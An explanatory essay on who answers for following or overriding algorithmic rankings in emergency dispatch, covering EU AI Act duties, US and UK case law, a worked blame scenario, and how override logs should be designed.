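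A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 partly supports her. An Uber test car, driving itself, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the operator in the driver's seat had been looking at her phone. It also found that Uber had assessed the risks poorly and done too little about operator complacency. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The operator was partly to blame because she could have watched the road, but Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly.

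After the Überlingen collision, by contrast, a Swiss court in 2007 found four employees of the air traffic control company, including managers, guilty of negligent homicide and gave three of them suspended prison sentences. The court never had to decide the controller's share of the blame, because a man whose wife and children died in the crash had killed the controller in 2004.

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, objects to the oversight rules themselves. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them, and that the promise of oversight makes flawed algorithms look acceptable. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the algorithm suits the task and that the proposed oversight works, and then to submit this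 justification to public review.

One reply is that somebody must still be able to stop a bad output, because even a good algorithm will occasionally put a choking child eleventh in the queue. The EU's legislators took this view in the preamble to the AI Act, where *Recital 73* (reproduced by Mishcon de Reya) calls for systems that respond to the human operator and, where appropriate, have built-in limits they cannot override.

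The evidence on accuracy partly supports both sides. Swedish dispatchers mostly did worse when they overrode a sound model, but child-welfare workers in Allegheny County caught many scores that a fault had made too low. The two positions are also closer than they look. Green asks agencies only to stop treating a person's presence as proof of safety, not to remove the person. An agency can accept that and keep the override if it can show that the algorithm is good enough even when staff catch few of its mistakes.

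The same reasoning applies to individual blame. It is fair to ask a dispatcher why she did not override if she could see the problem, had time to act and had permission. If sixty calls were waiting and her centre bans overrides, that question should go to whoever arranged the work that way. *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*, a University of Miami School of Law summary of a talk by Elish, makes the related point that the phrase "human in the loop" suggests human judgement can always prevail, although in practice control is shared in more complicated ways.

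### Stanford's vaccine list

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine, a hospital group in California, used an algorithm to decide which staff would get its first 5,000 or so doses of COVID-19 vaccine. ProPublica reported that the list included only seven of more than 1,300 residents and fellows, the doctors in training who do much of the work on hospital wards. The people who could have overridden the algorithm had days to do it.

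MIT Technology Review published the formula, which gave each employee up to 3.48 points for age, job and state health guidelines. Employees aged 65 and over or 25 and under got an extra half point, but few residents qualified because most are in their late twenties or thirties. Job points depended on how common COVID-19 was among staff in the same role and department, and the formula treated infections caught at home the same as those caught from patients. Residents rotate between departments, so they had no fixed department to earn points from. The list included some senior doctors who had been working from home.

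No machine learning was involved, and anyone with the formula and a few staff records could have found the problem by hand. The chief residents wrote in a letter that, as they understood it, the error had come to light on Tuesday 15 December and leaders had decided not to revise the list before releasing it on Thursday. The residents did not identify who made that decision.

When the residents protested on Friday, a Stanford manager told them that ethicists and infectious disease experts had worked on the algorithm for weeks, but that it clearly hadn't worked right. Stanford's official statement was better because it apologised, took complete responsibility for errors in carrying out the plan and promised to revise it.

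The manager's explanation reverses Elish's pattern, because it shifts blame from people to the machine. But the formula calculated what its designers had specified. They answer for leaving out contact with patients, and whoever saw the results on Tuesday and let them stand answers for failing to override them. A simple rule change would have given each resident the points for the department where they were currently working. But vaccinating all 1,300 residents would have used about 26% of the doses and made as many other employees wait. Some of those employees would have been nurses on the same wards, so the leaders would still have had to choose whom to move down the list.

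### Which tools the EU's AI Act covers

The AI Act assigns some of the responsibility in advance by giving separate duties to the *provider*, which develops an AI system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. The strictest of these duties apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Point 5(d) of its Annex III includes systems intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, to dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid, or to set dispatch priorities, as well as systems for triaging emergency patients.

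The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so the Act probably doesn't cover a scripted dispatch protocol or a formula like Stanford's. It would cover a trained model that scores the same callers.

In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission reads point 5(d) to mean that a tool that only makes recommendations can still be high-risk. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, and a human decision-maker does not change that purpose. Human involvement matters only if the provider claims an exemption, for example because the system does a narrow procedural task or prepares for a person's assessment. A system that profiles people does not qualify for the exemption. The examples below come from the draft and the Commission's web page *Essential Services*.

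| Tool | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Software that grades emergency calls by urgency and routes responders | High-risk |
| An assistant that listens to a call and helps the call-taker judge its severity | High-risk |
| An alert that a call waiting in the queue may be life-threatening | High-risk |
| Wildfire software that clearly recommends where to send staff | High-risk |
| Weather-risk data that helps a commander decide where to place crews in advance | Covered, but exempt |
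| A live picture of where casualties are, without ranking them | Covered, but exempt |
| Transcription that picks out relevant words in an unclear call | Not covered |
| General forecasts of floods or wildfires | Not covered |

On this reading, the Swedish risk score and the Copenhagen cardiac-arrest alert would both be high-risk, although a person made the decision each time. A supplier would not avoid that classification by splitting a product into parts. Transcription alone is not covered, but if the transcript feeds a model that scores the call, the two count as one system under the draft.

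The two tools for placing crews differ only slightly. People make the final decision with both, and the difference seems to be that one recommends an allocation while the other supplies information for it. A supplier will be tempted to describe its ranking as information rather than a recommendation. The draft is also badly worded in places. It refers to systems that "dispatch emergency healthcare patient triage systems", although its examples make clear that it means software for ranking patients in emergency departments.

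The guidelines do not appear to be final. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance company, the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. The final version will not be binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, although national authorities are expected to follow the Commission's approach.

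### What suppliers and ambulance services will have to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Overseers must also be able to decide not to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it safely. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room for argument about how they apply to a decision that takes ten seconds. The article requires confirmation by a second person only for certain biometric identification systems, so dispatch services can decide whether overrides need approval.

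The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An ambulance service that forbids everyone in the control room to override an AI score would have trouble meeting this duty. It could give the authority to override only to the shift supervisor, because the article leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. But a supervisor who oversees 20 call-takers and cannot hear their calls may lack the necessary support.

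These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets 2 December 2027 as the start date for systems listed in Annex III, 16 months later than originally planned. For triage tools that also count as medical devices and fall under the Act's rules for regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028.

A system already in use on the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but one intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The regulation puts that date in a paragraph about systems already on the market, so a public ambulance service that introduces a new risk score in 2028 should not count on the extra two years. Cooley, a law firm, however, lists 2030 as the deadline for public authorities' systems in general.

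The delay was partly due to late technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that a standard on quality management had just been published and that the others for high-risk systems were still in development.

Article 27 comes closer to what Green wants. From December 2027, it will require certain deployers, including public bodies, to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. The assessment must also cover how human oversight will work. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is taking comments on a template for these assessments until 15 January 2027. The deployer must send the results to the national authority but does not need the public's approval, and it can describe its oversight without proving that staff can do it well.

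### Federal policy and immunity in the United States

The nearest American equivalent is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It classifies AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, and it presumes that AI used in safety-critical functions of emergency services is high-impact. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators and provide for human oversight and appeals. Agencies had a year to comply, after which they must stop using noncompliant systems unless officials grant a waiver.

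The "principal basis" test could exclude a score that a dispatcher weighs as one factor among several, whereas the EU draft would include it. The bigger difference is that M-25-21 binds only federal agencies, while cities, counties and states run nearly all American 911 centres. A county that buys the same software as a federal agency has no duty under the memorandum to let its staff override the software.

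Legal liability for a mistake depends mostly on state law. A federal statute, 47 U.S.C. § 615a, protects 911 centres, their employees and their vendors from liability for mobile and internet calls at least as much as state law protects them for landline calls. In California, emergency staff and their public employers are generally liable only for bad faith or gross negligence, which means an extreme departure from reasonable care. The state's Supreme Court applied this rule to a 911 dispatcher in *Eastburn v. Regional Fire Protection Authority* (2003). An ordinary misjudgement about whose call should come first would not meet that standard.

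Immunity lets a call-taker decide quickly without fear of being sued for an honest mistake. But someone harmed by a careless ranking may receive no compensation, and the centre has less reason to fix the problem. The federal statute mentions vendors, but no court seems to have decided whether it protects a supplier whose AI model ranked a call wrongly.

A promise of help can create liability that would not otherwise exist. In *DeLong v. County of Erie* (1983), a woman called 911 about a burglar, and the call-taker told her that help would come right away but recorded the wrong address. The burglar killed her. New York's highest court upheld an $800,000 award, reasoning that the county had assured her of help and that she had relied on it.

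### Kent v Griffiths

Reassurance also mattered in the leading English case. In February 1991 a doctor called an ambulance for Tracey Kent, a pregnant woman having a severe asthma attack at home in London. The ambulance took 40 minutes to arrive. When her husband and the doctor rang again, they were told it was coming. She stopped breathing, suffered brain damage and lost the baby. The trial judge found that the ambulance should have arrived at least 14 minutes sooner, and that the family would have driven her to hospital if they had known how long it would take.

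In *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), the Court of Appeal upheld the judgment against the London Ambulance Service. It held that the service owed the patient a duty of care once it had accepted the call. But Lord Woolf, who gave the leading judgment, stressed that an ambulance had been available and that no other patient had needed it more. He said that different considerations could apply if a claim challenged how a service allocated scarce resources. A claim about an override during a shortage would do that, so the decision gives a patient displaced by an override less help than it may seem to.

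The same kind of mistake may have different consequences for the police. In 2009 one Welsh force graded a 999 call from Joanna Michael as needing an immediate response, then passed it to a second force without mentioning that her former partner had threatened to kill her. The second force gave the call a lower priority, and he killed her before officers arrived. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court held by five to two that the police had owed her no duty of care in negligence, although her family could pursue a human rights claim.

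In a more recent case, *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), the Supreme Court held a hospital trust responsible for the misleading waiting time its receptionist gave a man with a head injury. The receptionist told him he would wait four or five hours, when a nurse would have seen him within 30 minutes. He went home and suffered permanent brain damage. A dispatch centre that moves someone down the queue should therefore correct any waiting time it has already given them, so that they can decide whether to find another way to hospital.

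### One night, divided four ways

Suppose a public ambulance service in an EU country introduces a new AI risk score in January 2028. In March the supplier issues an update that treats a blank answer about breathing as "normal". Another customer reports the fault, but nine days later the supplier has still not warned anyone else. The service installs the update without testing it on past calls. Its policy allows only the duty manager to override the score.

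Then a river floods. At 20:30 and 20:50, crews tell the duty manager that patients with low scores could hardly breathe. He is moving vehicles out of a flooded station and does not follow up on their reports. At 21:10 a man calls about his 70-year-old father, whose lips look blue. The line is bad, and the call-taker leaves the breathing question blank. The father's score puts him ninth in the queue. The call-taker asks the manager to move him up, but the manager is on the phone and takes 12 minutes to answer her. The father's heart stops before an ambulance arrives.

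The call-taker recognised the danger and asked the only person who was allowed to act. Her mistake was leaving the answer blank, when she could have asked the question again and corrected the input without anyone's permission. A reviewer should raise this with her, but it is a small part of what went wrong. If the family sues, they will normally sue the service, which is liable for its employees' negligence. A nurse or paramedic may also have to explain their actions to a professional regulator.

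The manager had two warnings that the scores were wrong and sole authority to override them, so he answers for a failure to override. But the service gave him no deputy on a night when he was certain to be busy, which makes it hard to argue that he had the support Article 26 requires.

The service also answers for the untested update. Once it had reason to think that the score put patients at risk, Article 26 would have required it to suspend the score and inform the supplier and the authorities. The article makes no exception for when sorting calls by hand would be worse. This service could have dropped the score and kept the protocol's priority codes, but a service that relied entirely on the AI would have had to break the rule or lose its only ranking.

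The supplier answers for the fault and for its nine days of silence. The AI Act provides for fines but does not itself compensate the family. A separate EU directive on product liability, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. The family would have to prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the supplier was careless. Under the directive, someone else's contributing mistake does not reduce a supplier's liability to the victim, so the supplier could not escape the family's claim by pointing out that the manager should have overridden the score. This answers part of Elish's worry.

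| Who | What they answer for | What no court seems to have decided |
|---|---|---|
| Call-taker | Leaving the breathing answer blank | Whether it is negligent to accept an AI score that she doubts |
| Duty manager | Ignoring two warnings about low scores | How soon after such warnings he must change the ranking |
| Ambulance service | Installing the update untested and giving one busy person sole authority to override | Whether such an arrangement satisfies Article 26 |
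| Supplier | The fault and the late warning | When a wrong ranking counts as a defect in software that everyone expects to be wrong sometimes |

Now suppose the manager had answered at once and moved the father to the front. A woman with stomach pain, who had been ahead of him, then died of a burst artery while waiting. Given what anyone knew at the time, the father needed the ambulance more, so the override was right and nobody should be blamed for it. The service might still have to answer for failing to call her back, or for letting her believe that help was twenty minutes away when it was now forty. No court seems to have decided whether a service can owe damages for the override itself to a patient whose ambulance it delayed. *Kent v Griffiths* left the question open in England, and in California her family would have to prove bad faith or gross negligence.

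## What should the log record?

An *override log* records what an algorithm recommended, what staff did instead, who decided, when and why. To divide responsibility after a crisis, a reviewer also needs to know what the manager had heard by the time of the decision and when the call-taker asked for help. A centre needs the log to find out whether its overrides help patients, so the log has to include cases in which staff followed the recommendation.

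### A sample entry

The entry below is invented. On a cold, wet night, seven patients are waiting and an ambulance becomes free every 13 minutes. A dispatcher moves one patient from fifth in the queue to second.

| What a reviewer will ask | Entry | How it gets into the log |
|---|---|---|
| Which call and which software? | Call 2216; risk model, version 4.2 | Automatically |
| What did the model know? | Woman, 81; fall; hip pain; alert; breathing normally | Automatically |
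| What did it recommend? | 21:31:40: risk 8%, fifth of seven | Automatically |
| What did the dispatcher see? | The score and rank, but not the inputs | Automatically |
| What did she do? | 21:33:05: moved the call to second | Automatically |
| Who decided, and with what authority? | Dispatcher 14, under the policy for single calls; no approval needed | From her login; she would have to enter any spoken approval |
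| Why? | Fact missing from model: "On wet grass, 2°C, neighbour can't lift her" | Dispatcher picks a code and types |
| Who waited longer? | Calls 2209, 2211 and 2214, about 13 minutes each | Automatically |
| Did anyone check on them? | Nurse rang all three by 21:52; no change | Nurse types |
| When did the override end? | 21:49:10: ambulance assigned | Automatically |
| What happened to the patient? | Crew arrived 22:01; temperature 33.4°C, broken hip; admitted | Later, from crew and hospital records |
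| What happened to the others? | 2209 and 2214 treated at home; 2211 admitted with pneumonia | Later, from crew and hospital records |

General lists of log fields for AI systems cover about half of this. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in compliance with the EU's AI Act, checks for the system's identity, the time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator and any risk flags. It also checks that each entry is linked to the software version. The version matters because an update can change how a model treats the same answers, and a reviewer may need to rerun the old version.

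*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that such lists miss the human side of a decision, and that logs should also record when authority passes from one person to another, when someone was supposed to check the system, and who made the final decision. In a dispatch room, this should include unanswered requests. A log that starts only when somebody overrides the software would omit the call-taker's 12-minute wait for the duty manager during the flood.

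The log should also have a separate field for what the dispatcher saw. If 60 calls are waiting and her screen shows only the first 20, the fortieth call isn't visible to her, and it would be unfair to judge her as if she had read it.

Several programs may contribute to one ranking. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that when a decision is spread over several AI agents, no single log contains all of it. The same could happen in a centre where one program transcribes the call, another scores the transcript and CAD sorts the queue. The simplest remedy is for all three to log the same call number, so that their records can be matched.

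A rule change needs one log entry for the order and a tag on every call it affects. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a requirement from the software-security organisation OWASP that fits the order well: the log should record who approved it, when, with what parameters and with what result. For a dispatch order, the parameters are its exact wording and the condition for ending it. The tags let staff find everyone affected if the order turns out to be wrong.

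### Recording a reason under pressure

Software can fill in most of the sample entry. For example, it can list the patients who waited longer by comparing the queue just before the override with the queue just after. It can't supply the reason, because the caller mentioned the wet grass but the form had no place for it.

The eight words in the sample take about 12 seconds to type at 40 words a minute. That is acceptable once, but it is a long delay when another caller is waiting. The dispatcher could instead say the reason aloud on a recorded line, and the software could save a link to that moment in the recording. Transcription would make the reason searchable, though the centre should keep the audio in case the transcript contains a wrong word.

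Staff should also be able to finish an entry later, provided the log keeps both the time of the decision and the time of writing. A reason typed at 21:33 is better evidence of what the dispatcher was thinking than the same words typed at 23:40, after the crew has reported a temperature of 33.4°C. If she never gives a reason, the log should still mark the call as an override, as the zero at the end of a ProQA code does.

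### Reason codes or free text?

A short list of codes makes overrides easy to count. The list could follow the good reasons for overriding, and include one doubtful reason so that reviewers can find it:

- an answer is wrong and there is no time to correct it
- the software has no field for an important fact
- the patient's condition has changed
- the route to the patient is about to close
- a supervisor or official asked for it
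- other

Suppose dispatchers use the second code 30 times in a night. The count shows that the software is missing something, but a manager can't write a rule to fix it until she reads the comments and learns that 18 of the 30 patients depend on home oxygen. If the log has only free text, somebody has to read and sort every comment before counting anything. A language model can now do much of that sorting, but not when dispatchers leave the box empty or just write "clinical judgement".

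It makes sense for the log to ask for one reason code and a few words of explanation. The evidence comes from hospital alerts rather than dispatch. In two Saudi hospitals, the most used code gave no information about the patient, while reviewers in Boston found faulty alert rules by reading irritated comments. The list should not include a code for "clinical judgement", because it would probably be used just as often as the Saudi code and be just as uninformative.

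### People whose job is to keep the log

In a British major incident, a commander may have a *loggist*, a trained person who writes down the commander's decisions. NHS England's *Minimum Occupational Standards for Emergency Preparedness, Resilience and Response (EPRR)* (2022) requires the loggist to record, for a named decision-maker, the decisions, actions, options and reasons, and to hand the log over properly at the end of a shift.

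The *National Ambulance Service Command and Control Guidance* (2024) from NARU, the unit that coordinates English ambulance services' preparations for major incidents, also calls for a record of the options the commander considered and rejected. These can matter as much as the decision. If a manager kept using a faulty ranking because she had too few people to sort the calls by hand, the log should show reviewers that she considered switching it off.

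A commander without a loggist has to take notes and write them up in full within 24 hours. Gloucestershire County Council's *Incident management log book* requires decision-makers to make sure their decisions, actions and reasons are logged correctly, even if someone else writes the log.

American responders use ICS 214, a form from the Incident Command System that US agencies share. According to FEMA's *ICS-214*, anyone from a single crew upwards can use it to record notable activities, events and communications as they happen. Agencies later use the record to review the response and support reimbursement claims. The form is essentially a diary of one person's or one unit's work, so a manager who changes a ranking should add her reasons and the options she rejected.

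Loggists are well suited to recording rule changes, because a commander makes few of them and each affects many patients. One loggist could not follow 20 call-takers making single-case overrides, so a centre has to rely on software to record those.

### What the AI Act requires

European law will require much less than the sample entry contains. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and monitor the system, both after its sale and in use. These duties start to apply to dispatch tools in December 2027.

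The article lists minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those systems must record who verified a result, but a model that ranks emergency calls does not have to. The article does not mention the reason for an override or the people who waited longer because of it.

A supplier could therefore comply with Article 12 and still leave a reviewer unable to tell whether anybody was overseeing the system. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that, for AI agents, a bare log may meet part of the recording duty without showing that effective oversight was possible. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, says an organisational chart is not enough to prove oversight and calls for a named reviewer with authority to decide, a trigger for stepping in,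 an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

Recording which person acted can be harder than recording what the system did. At a company described in *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), staff set up logging for their AI product in about 32 hours of work over two days. The log identified the customer organisation but not the individual who had overseen the AI. Identifying the individual would have required changing the login system and might have conflicted with data privacy.

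The supplier must keep its automatic logs for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*), and Article 26 sets the same minimum for the service that uses the system (European Commission). Each duty covers only logs that the organisation itself controls. If the supplier stores everything on its own servers, the ambulance service may be obliged to keep few logs and may have trouble getting the rest after a dispute begins, so the contract should settle access to them.

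### Reporting a death or serious injury

Once the rules apply, a supplier must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning about it, or 10 days if someone has died. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how to do this. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank that reflects the 2026 delay to the Act, still lists that guidance as a draft.

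The ambulance service has to tell the supplier immediately, which means within 24 hours under the draft's interpretation, and then tell the authority. If the supplier doesn't answer within another 24 hours, its duties pass to the service. A service that matches its calls with hospital records once a month may not discover a death for weeks, so it should check for deaths, at least, much sooner.

The draft counts indirect harm, and one of its examples is a doctor who misses an otherwise easy-to-spot condition because a system wrongly classed the patient as low-risk. A dispatcher who leaves a patient in ninth place because the score was wrongly low seems to be in much the same position. But the draft excludes incidents caused by users' unexpected errors, and a mistaken override of a correct score might fall under that exclusion. The log may be the only way to tell the two cases apart.

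A supplier that finds a dangerous fault must tell the authorities before repairing it if the repair could affect a later investigation. The draft's examples of such repairs include software updates and changes to log files. Keeping an exact copy of the old version would let investigators reproduce the fault after the repair. For tools that are also medical devices, the AI Act's reporting duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because medical device law has its own reporting system.

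### Standards for AI logs and emergency calls

Technical standards may eventually specify some of what the Act leaves open. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 describes common capabilities and an information model for logging events in AI systems, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. Smith (2026) reported in June, in *Two standards, one architecture*, that the standard had reached its final draft but was not finished. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives June 2027 as the publication date for the European version.

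A second European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is meant to help suppliers comply with the Act itself. It went out for comment in May and covers AI systems in every sector. According to the German engineering association VDE, it includes events that help users monitor a system. Its table of contents has a section on the people who review a result, but only under remote biometric identification. Dispatch services will probably have to define their own override fields even after both standards are final.

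NENA's i3 standard for internet-based 911 networks includes a logging service that stores recordings and events such as transfers between centres, which helps a reviewer reconstruct how a call moved through the network. A centre would still have to add the model's ranking and the dispatcher's reason for rejecting it to that log.

### What the counts can show

Suppose that in one year a centre logs 2,000 occasions when an ambulance became free and at least two patients were waiting. Staff sent the ambulance to someone other than the model's top-ranked patient on 300 of them, an override rate of 15%. Crews found that the staff's patient was sicker than the model's in 165 of those 300 cases, so outcomes supported 55% of the overrides.

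If there are no ties, the staff were right 165 times and the model would have been right 135 times, so the overrides produced 30 more right choices. Overrides break even when staff are right 50% of the time. At 40%, staff would have made 60 fewer right choices than the model. This comparison treats every wrong choice as equally bad, but one override that gets an ambulance to a cardiac arrest in time may outweigh several that send one to the second-sickest patient.

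The override rate alone is a weak measure of quality. If it falls from 15% to 5%, the model may have improved, but staff may also have stopped checking its choices, or a new screen may have made overriding slower. A centre can distinguish these explanations by looking at whether the model's choices became more accurate and whether staff still open the call notes before accepting a choice.

Reviewers can't compare how often staff upgrade callers who need an interpreter and callers who don't unless the log records that need. The comparison also requires a large number of callers. Suppose staff upgraded 40 of 800 callers who spoke the dispatcher's language (5%) and 6 of 200 who needed an interpreter (3%). Chance could easily produce that gap, but it almost certainly couldn't if there were ten times as many callers and the percentages stayed the same.

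### The choice that staff did not make

A log cannot show what would have happened if the dispatcher had not moved the woman on the wet grass up from fifth place. Her ambulance would have set off at 22:28 instead of 21:49. She might have been dangerously cold by then, or the neighbour might have fetched a blanket. It is also uncertain whether waiting 13 more minutes made any difference to the patient with pneumonia.

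Reviewers can at least separate findings that depend on the wait from those that don't. The woman's hip was already broken when her neighbour called, but her temperature was probably falling while she waited for the ambulance. Reviewers can compare which patient was sicker more fairly if they rely on findings that the wait didn't affect.

A centre could also store some scores without showing them, as the Swedish trial did. Similar calls reach different dispatchers depending on who is on shift, so recording who was working would let the centre compare dispatchers much as researchers compared bail judges.

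### Logging agreements too

A log that contains only overrides cannot show whether staff override too rarely. Suppose 100 patients had to stop for breath while speaking, a sign the model does not use. Staff moved up 40 of them, and 28 of those 40 turned out to be sicker than the patient they overtook. If 30 of the 60 patients whom staff left in place were also sicker than the patient who went ahead of them, staff were overriding far too rarely. If only 6 of the 60 were sicker, staff were picking out the right patients. The log would show 28 out of 40 either way.

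The software should automatically record every recommendation that staff accept and how long it was on the screen before they accepted it. A dispatcher who accepts a recommendation after half a second has probably not compared the patients, so a reviewer should not count her acceptance as a second opinion.

### How overrides can mislead the next model

Developers often retrain a model on recent calls and their outcomes. If overrides work, they can make dangerous calls look safe.

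Suppose 200 patients depend on home oxygen during a power cut, and 20% of them would become critically ill after an ordinary wait. Staff move 150 of them up the queue, and with faster help only 6 of those (4%) become critically ill. Of the 50 who wait as usual, 10 become critically ill. The total is 16 of the 200, or 8%.

A developer who looks only at the outcomes will train the new model to predict 8% instead of 20%, and the model will rank such patients lower in the queue. If staff then trust the new score and stop overriding it, 40 of the next 200 such patients will become critically ill. The opposite error occurs with displaced patients, because some get worse while they wait longer, and the model learns to treat people like them as more urgent than they were.

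The developer can use an override log to see which patients got faster help. Training on the other 50 patients alone may not be enough, because staff may have left their priority unchanged because they sounded well. The developer needs to account for how long each patient waited and what staff knew when they chose. It would also be sensible to test the new model on patients from before the overrides began.

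### Reviewing 152 deaths in Denmark

In *Preventable deaths following emergency medical dispatch*, Andersen, Johnsen and colleagues (2014) reviewed the deaths of people in three Danish regions who had called the emergency number, had not got an ambulance with lights and sirens, and had died the same day. The review was possible because the dispatch software held each patient's civil registration number, which every Danish resident has. The researchers could therefore link the calls to the national record of deaths and then to hospital files.

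Over 18 months, the study found 94,488 calls with a lower priority and 192 deaths on the day of the call. It excluded 40 of the deaths because the records had too little detail, half of them after one region's filing system failed. Three senior anaesthetists with no ties to the dispatch centres studied the files and call recordings for the other 152, then met for two days to discuss them.

The panel judged none of the deaths definitely preventable and 18 potentially preventable. In 13 of those 18, the call-taker had not used the dispatch protocol or had used it incorrectly. In one case, a son had found his 77-year-old mother on the floor. The call-taker coded a possible fracture, although the son says twice on the recording that she is having severe trouble breathing. The code would look reasonable to anyone who read only the dispatch record.

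In the other five cases, the call-taker responded adequately to what the caller said, although a faster response might have saved the patient. A centre that judges staff only by outcomes would have blamed those five call-takers as well.

The complaint code was "unclear problem" in 7 of the 18 potentially preventable deaths. Some problems are unclear on the telephone, but a reviewer learns little from that code and would learn little from an override log full of "other". A reviewer also cannot tell from a missing protocol code whether the call-taker forgot the protocol or deliberately departed from it. A field for the reason would have distinguished the two.

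Incomplete records may have hidden more deaths than the 40 exclusions suggest. About 39% of the 314,134 calls that reached the centres had no valid registration number or no protocol code, so Andersen and colleagues could not include them. If those calls had the same mix of priorities and the same death rate as the rest, they would include about 120 more same-day deaths. The true number could be much lower, because some calls may have been duplicates or false alarms. The researchers found no sign that the missing data had biased their results.

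The panel also knew that every patient had died, and it reviewed no calls from survivors. Call-takers may have misused the protocol just as often when nothing went wrong. In a Norwegian study that the researchers cite, call-takers followed a similar protocol in only 75% of calls on average. A centre that reviews its overrides could avoid this by mixing in calls that ended well and hiding the outcome until reviewers have judged the decision. It should also include patients who got a fast response they did not need, because those responses may have delayed somebody else's ambulance.

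### Clocks and altered entries

Telephones, CAD, radio recorders and vehicles may each have their own clock. Suppose the telephone system's clock is 90 seconds ahead of CAD's. At 20:15:20 on the recording, a caller mentions that his father's lips are blue. The call-taker overrides the score at 20:14:10 in CAD. She seems to have acted 70 seconds before the caller mentioned the blue lips, but she acted 20 seconds after.

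All the systems should take their time from one source, and staff should regularly check how far each has drifted. The log should also store the time zone, because 01:30 happens twice on the night the clocks go back in autumn. If staff have to work on paper, everyone should read the time from the same wall clock.

For paper logs, NARU uses the reminder "NO ELBOW": no erasures, leaves torn out, blank spaces, overwriting or writing outside the lines. RHN, a London hospital, also requires permanent ink (RHN, 2023). When a new commander takes over there, the outgoing commander rules a line under the last entry and signs it.

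A digital log can follow the same principle by letting staff add a correction without deleting the original. *Traccia* (2026) describes a logging platform that stores a *cryptographic hash* of each input and output, which is a short code calculated from the text that changes if even one letter is altered. Someone who can replace both the entry and its hash could still hide a change, so the centre should keep a copy of the hashes where its own administrators can't alter them.

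### Privacy and how long to keep the log

An override log contains health information about patients and a detailed record of how individual employees work. *Traccia* removes or replaces sensitive details before storing anything. A dispatch centre has to keep more detail, because a reviewer can't judge the override without knowing that the patient was 81 and lying outdoors. The centre can replace names with call and staff numbers, store the key linking numbers to names separately, and record everyone who uses it.

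Article 26 also requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Organisations that use such a system to help make decisions about people must tell those people too. The article does not specify how to tell someone who is calling about a cardiac arrest, but a public notice would at least not delay the call.

Retention periods vary widely. *AI logging under the EU AI Act*, an article on the German data-protection site datenschutz notizen, treats the Act's six months as a legal baseline for retention schedules. British ambulance services keep major-incident logs for at least 25 years. Six months is too short for many disputes. Tracey Kent's case, for example, reached the Court of Appeal nine years after the doctor called her ambulance. But keeping every detail of every ordinary call for 25 years would be hard to justify to patients. A centre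 could keep full logs of major incidents, deaths and complaints for that long, and remove identifying details from the rest once the time for claims has passed.

### Will staff override less if the log can be used against them?

The Norwegian dispatchers who called their protocol a lifeline already felt safer following it than relying on their own judgement. They would have more reason to feel that way if they had to explain every override in the log but never had to explain agreeing with the protocol. Some staff might then leave a dangerously low score unchanged, and others might enter a false answer to raise it, as they might if overrides were banned.

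Reviewers should examine accepted recommendations as well as overrides. If they look at 50 of each every month, a dispatcher who accepts the system's ranking and leaves a patient with blue lips in ninth place may also have to explain her choice. Reviewers should ask about both kinds of decision in the same way.

An American pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule can usually avoid a penalty by reporting it to NASA within ten days, and NASA removes the names before sharing what it has learned. A dispatch centre could adopt part of this model by promising not to discipline anyone for an honest mistake recorded in the log. It could not promise to keep the entries secret, because courts and regulators may demand them. It would also still have to act against someone who repeatedly moved friends up the queue.

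Removing all names from the log would also prevent the centre from telling dispatchers how their own choices turned out, which is probably the log's most valuable use for them. The centre could show each dispatcher her own results privately and give managers only shift totals, unless a reviewer finds a serious concern.
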